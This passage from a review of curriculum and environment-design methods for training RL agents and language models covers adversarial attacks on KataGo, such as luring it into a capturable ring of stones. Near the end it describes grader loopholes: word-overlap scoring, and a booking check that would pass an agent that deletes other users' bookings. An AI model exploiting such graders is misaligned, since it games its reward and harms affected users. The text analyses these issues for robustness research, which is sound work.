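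Robust PLR with CENIE also matched or beat the best of the other methods on each of 20 Formula 1 tracks. Robust PLR gets its levels from the same random generator with or without CENIE, so the improvement must come from which levels it stores and replays.

But variety may not be the only cause. On the walker, CENIE increased the share of possible states and actions that the student experienced, from 43 to 55 per cent with robust PLR and from 43 to 48 per cent with ACCEL. It also led ACCEL to replay more hard courses. To separate the effects of variety and difficulty, researchers would need to compare CENIE with a curriculum that chose equally hard courses without regard to novelty. The main comparisons also left out SFL and any control like DR-mixed.

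Another drawback of novelty is that an impossible level can be new to the student. CENIE adds the replay probabilities based on novelty and regret, so a high novelty rank alone can bring such a level back for training, even if its estimated regret is zero.

In the racing game, total estimated regret in the buffer stayed as high with CENIE as without it, or slightly higher. Teoh and colleagues suggest that novelty helps find high-regret levels because the student's value estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar situations. But unreliable estimates can also give high scores to levels the student has already mastered, as in JaxNav.

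### When more variety doesn't help

More kinds of environment can also make training worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained AI models that act on images and text, using a pool of 200 kinds of environment. As they added more kinds with total computation fixed, performance went up and down instead of steadily improving. This may be partly because each environment then gets a smaller share of the training.

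In the same study, a single model trained on a mixture of environments scored 43.2 on average, compared with 48.4 for separate models trained on one environment each. With text descriptions instead of images, the average fell only from 70.4 to 69.5. The rules were the same for images and text, so conflicting rules alone can't explain the larger loss. With images, training on one environment more often pushed the model's weights in a direction that hurt its performance on another.

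Zhu and colleagues therefore chose environments for the abilities they required, such as identifying a target's position. They added environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and avoiding those that overlapped or conflicted with earlier choices. Thirty environments covered all 72 of the main abilities they had identified, and training on these could produce better results than training on all 200.

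## Do these curricula remove failures or move them?

Training on an agent's failures usually fixes most of the ones it targets. The overall gain in robustness is less clear, because few studies count the failures that training creates or search for failures again afterwards. The clearest evidence comes from games, where newly trained opponents have repeatedly beaten agents that had learned to resist earlier ones.

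### Counting fixed and new failures

Suppose that an agent fails 300 of 10,000 solvable levels. After more training, it solves 260 of those but fails 180 levels that it used to solve:

| | Solves after training | Fails after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 9,520 | 180 | 9,700 |
| Failed before | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Total | 9,780 | 220 | 10,000 |

A test on the 300 known failures would show that training fixed 87 per cent of them. But the agent still fails 220 levels, so the total has fallen by only 27 per cent. All 220 are residual failures, and 180 of them are also relocated failures. Neither percentage measures harm. If the agent was only too slow on the 260 levels that training fixed, and now crashes on the 180 relocated failures, it may have become more dangerous.

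As in the regression test, the agent needs several attempts at each level. If an agent with a 97 per cent chance of success on every level were tested twice on 10,000 levels, with one attempt per level each time and no training in between, it would seem to fix about 291 failures and gain about 291 new ones.

### How hard is it to find another failure?

A failure count covers only the levels in the test. A second measure is how much effort a new search needs to find a failure in the trained agent. In the example, random sampling would find a failure after about 33 levels before training and about 45 afterwards. A search that learns from its results could be much faster, especially if the remaining failures have something in common, such as a long dead end near the start. Training could then remove 27 per cent of the failures without making the next one any harder for such a search to find.

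*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a game-playing agent's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that beats it a chosen share of the time. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because a better attack might need less computation. The result is easier to interpret as a share of the computation used to train the agent. If such an adversary takes 500 GPU-days (days on one graphics processor) to train and the agent took 10,000, the agent's relative robustness is at most 5 per cent.

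The search also has to suit the agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others, so repeating an old attack can make a newly trained agent look more robust than it is. Training attackers also takes a lot of compute. Samvelyan notes that MADRID, the program that searched for TiZero's weaknesses, needs no training, so rerunning it after each fix would take less compute.

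### A defence that new opponents got round

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this kind. In one game, a simulated humanoid has to get past another that blocks its way. The researchers trained an adversary to block one particular runner. The adversary won 87 per cent of games without touching the runner, by moving in ways that made the runner fall over. After the runner trained against this adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10 per cent.

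The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runner, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The new adversaries could also beat the original runner, so the defence training had neither created this weakness nor fixed it. A new adversary's win therefore shows only that the agent still has failures. To find out whether training created them, researchers need to run the same adversary against the old agent too.

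The defence created failures against normal opponents. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against them. Another runner trained against both the adversary and a normal opponent, and its loss rate against the normal one rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

### KataGo and the exploit that kept coming back

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found an adversary that can beat KataGo but loses to amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

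KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions based on the exploit. By May 2023, a version trained this way beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without searching ahead, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Retrained adversaries did much better. The table shows their results against successive versions of KataGo. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. The training compute includes that of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

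| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 |
| May 2024 | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 |

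The defence made the ring attack less reliable and increased the compute needed to train it. The new kind of attack took less compute than the original adversary, but it works less well when KataGo searches more. KataGo's own training compute had also nearly doubled by May 2024, so the ring attack's compute fell slightly as a share of it, from 10 to 9 per cent. Attackers can also start from an existing adversary. The last adversary in the table started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, and needed only 293 more GPU-days.

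A reader commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that training was just moving the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon". A KataGo developer gave a different explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings of stones can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways, and they rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, so it has many separate weaknesses of this kind. Each adversary finds one or two and is not rewarded for finding more, so fixing those leaves the rest.

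### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried to remove more of these weaknesses by repeating the process. They started from the undefended 2022 version and alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

The final version of KataGo could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, so the earlier fixes had lasted. Its training data still included games from every round, which probably helped. But one last adversary, trained against this version, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. That adversary could also beat every earlier version of KataGo, so the weakness it exploited was apparently there from the start. This fits the developer's explanation better than the balloon.

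The researchers also trained an adversary that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using 5 per cent as much computation as the defence. At 4,096 visits it won 4 per cent, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that setting. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat, but only when it searched a lot.

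This weakened its ordinary play. The final version lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended version it had started from when both used 4,096 search visits per move. Some of its failures had therefore moved from games against unusual opponents to games against a normal one.

Changing the type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but a retrained adversary still won 78 per cent of games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The test used 24 games from the original adversary, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to train a new one.

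### Do more varied opponents help?

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that earlier defences had failed because the agents met too few kinds of adversary. They trained agents against populations of opponents that were learning at the same time. They froze each agent after training and measured how long a new adversary had to train to beat it.

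In a version of LaserTag, new adversaries needed, on average, fewer than 15 million training steps to beat agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Adversaries needed almost twice as long to beat agents that had trained with 80 opponents, but they eventually did. Training the 80 opponents as well as the agent took about 81 times as much computation as training the agent alone.

In the second game, Simple Push, players compete over two landmarks, but only one player knows which landmark matters. The defence worked better in this game, and new adversaries had to train for at least as long as the agent had. Two opponents were enough, and 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game allows only a handful of broad strategies. Both games are very simple, so it is unclear how many opponents would be needed for a game like Go.

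Later results also show partial gains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against fixed agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents that had trained against other learning agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but human players could still beat some of them quite consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) studied attackers that tamper with an agent's actions. In the three training runs where the defence had clearly worked, the agents also resisted newly trained attackers, but in the other runs they remained vulnerable.

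In cooperative games, adversaries can refuse to cooperate, like the partners that ROTATE was designed to avoid. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary brought every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins. The researchers therefore also used adversaries whose play had to make sense with some possible partner. Agents trained with these adversaries, including in a variant of PAIRED, scored well against two kinds of new attack.

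### Levels don't look for weaknesses

These results may be too pessimistic for an agent that faces varied levels but no opponent. Suppose an agent fails whenever it meets either of two wall patterns, each found in 1 in 10,000 random mazes. Teaching it to handle one pattern would halve its failures on random mazes, but an opponent that could build either pattern would still beat it every time.

A maximum-regret teacher acts like an opponent only during training. After that, the agent's failure rate depends on how often it encounters situations it still can't handle. The agent faces an opponent again if someone can arrange the environment on purpose, for example by placing obstacles where a delivery robot will get stuck.

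Levels may also offer less variety than opponents. Czempin and Gleave compare their results with earlier work in which adversaries could only disturb a robot's physics. In that work, adding more adversaries soon stopped helping, perhaps because limited disturbances allow fewer strategies than a second player has. A walker course with eight parameters may therefore be easier to cover than a game of Go. But mazes can have a vast number of wall patterns, so a teacher could miss many of them.

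### When ordinary cases get worse

Training on difficult cases can also cause failures on ordinary ones. Two studies found this in agents trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their observations. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that such training made agents less sensitive to some image features but newly sensitive to others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that the trained agents handled more natural changes to their observations worse than ordinary agents did.

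A curriculum can have a similar effect by giving the agent a wrong idea of how common things are. Suppose that a car can't see whether the road ahead is icy, and that its rewards are as follows:

| Policy | Dry road | Icy road | Average if 5% of roads are icy | Average if 40% are icy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −50 | 7 | −14 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If 5 per cent of real roads are icy, driving fast is better on average. But if the teacher makes 40 per cent of the training roads icy because they are hard, the agent learns to drive slowly everywhere. Its reward on real roads is then 6 per trip instead of 7. An agent that could see the ice would avoid this problem, because it could slow down only where necessary.

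Minimax regret also favours driving slowly, because the regret is at most 4, on a dry road, while the regret of driving fast is 56 on ice. The agent's caution is therefore a mistake only for someone who knows how common ice is and cares about average performance.

### SAMPLR: practising on ice without expecting it

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. The simplest remedy is to sample the hidden feature at its real-world frequency and let the teacher choose everything else. The car then learns the right odds of ice but gets little practice driving on it.

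Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the teacher choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step:

1. The program works out how likely ice is, given its real frequency and what the agent has experienced so far on this road.
2. It draws a new hidden situation with those odds and sets up a second simulator to match.
3. The agent's action plays out in the second simulator, and the agent learns from the result.

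In the experiments, each track had its own rate of ice, which averaged about 6 per cent across tracks. If the car finds ice on four of the first ten sections it crosses, the program raises its estimate for the rest of the track to 19 per cent. It uses this figure even if the teacher picked the track because 60 per cent of it is icy.

The researchers first tested the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one of the fruits gives a reward, and the agent can't observe which. The apple is right 70 per cent of the time and worth 3 points, while the banana is right 30 per cent of the time and worth 10. Always choosing the banana is best because it averages 3 points, against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually right, since this raised the agent's regret, and its agents did worst. Domain randomisation used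 the right odds, but its agents had trouble getting through the rooms and averaged about 1 point. Keeping the odds at 70 to 30 and letting the teacher choose the rooms worked well.

They then tested racing agents on Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with real ice frequency | SAMPLR |
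|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's agents did best on icy tracks and were about as good as any others on realistic ones, so they didn't trade ordinary performance for robustness. Robust PLR did worst in every row because it gave its agents less ice than domain randomisation did, not because it made them too cautious. It probably gave them less ice because cars can earn more reward on dry tracks, which makes regret higher there. A curriculum can therefore make a hazard seem too common or too rare.

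The method requires a simulator that can reset to an exact situation in the middle of an episode. Its users also have to know how common the hidden feature really is, or estimate it from data.

### DRED: starting from real examples

Often no one can specify how common different levels are, but some real examples are available. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses such examples to keep the training levels realistic. It was tested on mazes with a hidden goal, where moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Most mazes that the simulator can produce don't follow this pattern, and some reverse it.

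DRED starts with 512 realistic mazes. It trains a neural network to imitate them and generates new mazes by blending pairs of the original ones. A new maze can enter the level buffer only if the agent has solved it at least once. The agent trains mostly on the original mazes at first and gradually gets more generated ones.

The researchers measure how far a curriculum has drifted from realistic levels with the ShiftGap:

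ShiftGap = Σᵢ P(i) V(i) − (1/N) Σⱼ V(j)

Here V is the agent's average return on a level. The first sum covers the levels in the buffer, weighted by how often the curriculum picks them. The second weights the N original levels equally. If the agent averages 0.8 on the levels it practises and 0.5 on the originals, the gap is 0.3. A large gap means good results in training don't carry over to realistic levels.

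Agents trained by domain randomisation, robust PLR or ACCEL did poorly even on the 512 realistic mazes. On 2,048 new realistic mazes, DRED's agents earned 1.2 times as much reward as agents trained by the next best method. They also solved twice as many of 448 rare but realistic mazes, and three times as many of 216 mazes with nine times the area.

DRED had an advantage in this comparison because the other UED methods didn't use the 512 examples. But ACCEL didn't match DRED even when it started from the same examples, because its edits soon produced unrealistic mazes. The researchers also designed the task so that training on unrealistic mazes would hurt performance, so the difference would probably be smaller where almost any solvable level is realistic.

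### Which UED studies measured new failures?

SAMPLR and DRED were tested on both ordinary and unusual levels, which can reveal a loss of ordinary skill. But both studies report averages, which can hide losses on individual levels. Other UED studies also differ in what they could detect:

| Study | Comparison | Could it show new failures? |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, PLR and MAESTRO experiments | Average results on held-out levels | No |
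| ACCEL | Saved students on levels from the final buffer | Only on those levels |
| Minecraft curriculum | Success on each of 107 items during training | Yes, and it found lost skills |
| SFL in JaxNav | Different methods on the same levels | Yes, between methods |
| Gilewicz and colleagues' robots | Different methods on the same terrains | Yes, between methods |

The wrong-goal experiments also compared agents trained with different methods. The table at the start of this section requires results from the same agent before and after further training, which none of the last three comparisons provide.

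JaxNav still provides the best evidence that a UED method can remove far more failures than it creates. If we treat domain randomisation as the "before" and SFL as the "after", SFL removed 152 of the 179 near-constant failures and added one. Under the stricter standard of solving a level at least 90 per cent of the time, new failures offset about 7 per cent of SFL's gains, compared with 69 per cent in the invented example.

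These figures pool ten training runs per method, so a single agent could have lost more. They also come from random levels, so a search aimed at SFL's agents might still find failures quickly, as new adversaries did with KataGo.

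## How are these methods used with language models?

Researchers combine UED with language models in two ways. A language model can be the teacher and write levels for another agent, or it can be the student and train on tasks that a teacher chooses or writes. Both approaches use scores that UED researchers tested in mazes and games, but their tasks are harder to check.

### Writing levels as code

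In the survival game Craftax, earlier UED methods choose only a random seed, which determines the terrain. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, in which a language model writes each level as a Python program. The program can place resources and monsters, give the agent tools, set a goal and change rules such as how much damage monsters do. DiCode repeats these steps:

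1. It picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no children yet, or only children that the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level in words.
3. The model turns the description into code.
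4. The agent plays the new level briefly, and DiCode discards the level if the code crashes.
5. The agent trains on new levels, replayed old levels and the ordinary game, which gets a fifth of the steps.

For example, one level taught the agent to make iron armour by giving it workbenches and nearby resources. Once the agent did well on this level, the language model wrote a version without this help and with a longer list of goals.

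Step 4 shows that the code runs, but not that the goal is reachable. An impossible level can therefore enter training, although it can never become a parent.

Craftax also gives small rewards for things like eating and gathering wood, and an agent may collect these and ignore the level's goal. Its low success rate then misleads the language model by making the level look too hard. DiCode therefore gives a bonus reward for reaching the goal, of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

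The researchers trained agents for 2 billion steps in each of eight runs and tested them in 1,024 new worlds. The other methods were domain randomisation, PLR, SFL and ordinary training without a curriculum.

| Result in the ordinary game | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
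| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

The mean return of 41.6 came from ordinary training, and none of the earlier UED methods improved on it. Choosing terrain probably helps little when the agent struggles mainly with a long chain of skills.

DiCode's advantage depended on both letting the language model change levels freely and giving it information about the agent. When the model could set only goals, the mean return fell to 42.8. When it could change everything but received no information about the agent or the parent level, the return was 41.1. Picking parent levels at random gave a higher return of 46.4, but those agents almost never defeated the gnomes.

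These results are averages over worlds, not measures of the worst ones.

### Frontier Learning: a language model as the student

Reasoning models often train by attempting each problem several times and reinforcing the answers that score above the average for that problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no answer is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model masters it.

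Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, apply the ideas behind PLR and ACCEL to this kind of training. They use programs that generate problems and check the answers. One program generates problems about the probability of a given result when rolling several dice, and its settings are the number of dice and the number of faces. Each combination of settings is a difficulty level, at which the program can generate many problems.

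If the model solves a problem in s of n attempts, the estimated regret is

regret = 1 − s/n if s ≥ 1, and 0 if s = 0

Suppose a difficulty level produces three problems, and the model solves the first in 0 of eight attempts, the second in 2 and the third in 8. The estimates are 0, 0.75 and 0, so the average is 0.25. In practice, the program averages over a moving window of recent results.

As with learnability, the problem with no successes gets no weight, even if it is solvable and its true regret is therefore close to 1. Giving it no weight makes some sense for the next training step, because the model couldn't learn from eight failures anyway.

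With eight attempts, the estimate is highest on average for problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time. Learnability is highest for problems that it solves half the time, so Frontier Learning favours somewhat harder problems than SFL does.

The program ranks difficulty levels by

priority = average regret + 0.05 × training steps since the level was last sampled

After 15 steps without being sampled, a difficulty level gains 0.75, as much as if the model had solved each of its problems in two of eight attempts. PLR has a similar correction. In one test, removing this correction from Frontier Learning hardly changed accuracy, which was 38.8 per cent without it and 39.2 per cent with it.

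At each training step, the program picks four difficulty levels. It replaces some with random ones and changes one setting in some of the others, most often where the model has mixed results. The table shows mean accuracy over four runs on difficulty levels excluded from training.

| Task | Training steps | Best other method | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 200 | 44.7% | 50.9% |
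| Sokoban | 200 | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Dice probabilities | 500 | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Finding the largest island in a grid | 500 | 52.0% | 73.7% |

The gains were much larger in the two longer experiments, where the other methods stopped improving after about 200 steps. On the dice task, most of the difference came from modifying settings that had already proved useful. Without those modifications, accuracy was 33.5 per cent, even though the program still added random difficulty levels. Frontier Learning took about 28 hours on this task and PLR took 19, but Frontier Learning had reached 68 per cent accuracy after 19 hours.

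Faro and colleagues also report accuracy for easy, medium and hard problems. In the two arithmetic tasks with 200 steps, all methods did about equally well on the hard problems. This breakdown is more informative than a single average, but it isn't a worst-case test, because they defined difficulty by the settings rather than by where each model failed.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

Zhu and colleagues chose 30 of 200 environments based on the abilities the environments required, but didn't generate any new kinds of environment. They made the selection before training, using records of how two models behaved in each environment. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did in environments it hadn't trained in.

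| Training | Success in single-turn tasks | Normalised return in multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 30 chosen by ability, with a difficulty curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Training on all 200 environments improved results in single-turn tasks but made them slightly worse in multi-turn ones. Without the rule to avoid environments that conflicted with one another, the selection lost nearly all its advantage over a random selection.

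The difficulty curriculum adapts to the student model. It starts with small puzzles and text that describes the image or explains the rules. As the model improves, the puzzles get larger and the program gradually removes the text. The curriculum sometimes returns to earlier stages to limit forgetting.

All these figures are averages over environments, and the researchers acknowledge that their computing budget may have been too small to train the model fully in some of them.

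### Tasks that adapt to tool-using agents

In *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes tasks and another learns to solve them by calling tools. The task writer earns the most when the agent succeeds on half of a batch:

reward = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where p is the agent's success rate on the batch and β controls how quickly the reward falls. This favours the same success rate as learnability. But because p is an average over several tasks, a batch of half trivial and half impossible tasks would earn the full reward, although the agent could learn nothing from it.

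Guo and colleagues report that their agent's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. To test the effect of adaptation more fairly, they compared it with an agent whose task writer kept producing new tasks but never learned from the results. The agent with the adaptive task writer scored 12.3 per cent higher on one benchmark's validation tasks. All the benchmark scores they report are averages.

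*SPADE* uses a single language model as both designer and student. The designer writes a complete environment as code, along with a hint. The student attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in average return is the estimated regret. In one environment, the hint raised the return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimate was 0.35. The student with the hint acts as PAIRED's antagonist, so the estimate is again zero when the student fails a solvable task both with and without the hint. The designer's full reward also favours environments where the student wins 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

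The largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on one tool-use benchmark and by 4 to 6 points on two others. These tests didn't include a matching agent trained on fixed tool-use environments, so they don't isolate the effect of adaptation. The experiments with generated games did include this comparison, and the average score over eight reasoning and coding benchmarks was 58.3 with SPADE, 53.0 with the best fixed set and 50.2 before training.

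The best fixed set raised the overall average by 2.8 points but lowered the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 61.5 to 56.9. SPADE raised the scores on all eight benchmarks, though each score is itself an average.

*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and adapts the help the agent gets during training. Suppose an agent guesses an airport code, gets the error "no available route" and gives up. SEAL classifies such failures by fixed rules and adds advice for the most common kinds, without revealing the answer. The advice is absent during testing. After SEAL training, one model solved 40.25 per cent of 400 new tasks, compared with 30.75 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers ran each method only once and report averages overall and for four kinds of task. Because the tasks and the grader never change, SEAL avoids most of the problems that generated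 tasks create.

### Is a generated task solvable?

A path search can show whether a maze is solvable, but there is no equally simple check for a task that involves a database, several tools and a written request. The request may need a tool that doesn't exist or a record that isn't in the database. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built environments from reusable parts, so that repairing one part could fix many environments. A round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6 to 88.3 per cent.

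SPADE tests whether its tool-use environments start correctly and asks a language model whether some tool can meet each success condition. This can catch a missing tool, but the whole task may be impossible even if each condition can be met separately. A successful attempt is better evidence that a task is solvable, if the grader is right. But as with the walking robots' terrains, relying on successful attempts misses solvable tasks that every agent fails.

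### Graders that the student can exploit

Written answers are harder to grade than maze runs, where a program can easily check whether the agent has reached the goal. GenEnv grades written answers by measuring their similarity to a reference answer, for example by counting shared words. If the reference is "book the 9:40 train to Leeds" and the agent answers "book the 9:40 train to Leicester", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83, although the city is wrong.

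Many systems check results with code. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Challenging agents, which pair each generated task with a program that tests the outcome. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) make working copies of real websites, where agents set themselves tasks and a program checks the results. Their agents also improved on websites they hadn't trained on.

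Code can still check the wrong thing. A test that only checks whether a new booking exists would pass an agent that also deleted everyone else's bookings. An adaptive teacher can make such a flaw more harmful. If the student finds the exploit in about half its attempts, the task appears to have high learnability, so the teacher offers more tasks like it. Once the exploit always works, the task appears mastered and the real failure no longer affects the score.

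### A task space without a clear boundary

The minimax-regret guarantee covers a defined level space, and a CVaR test needs a way to draw levels from that space. Frontier Learning has both the space and a way to draw from it, because its programs have a limited range of settings. Faro and colleagues tested 7 to 16 difficulty levels per task, with 200 problems each. Researchers could use the same programs to measure success on the worst 1 per cent of problems.

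A language model that writes code has no such list of settings. It can in principle write almost any environment, but it may keep writing the same few. SPADE bases its environments on passages from outside documents to prevent this. Without these passages, the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Even with them, there is no obvious way to draw a fair sample of all possible environments, so "the worst 1 per cent" depends on who or what wrote the test. DiCode avoids this problem by using generated levels only for training, and it tests its agents in ordinary Craftax worlds.
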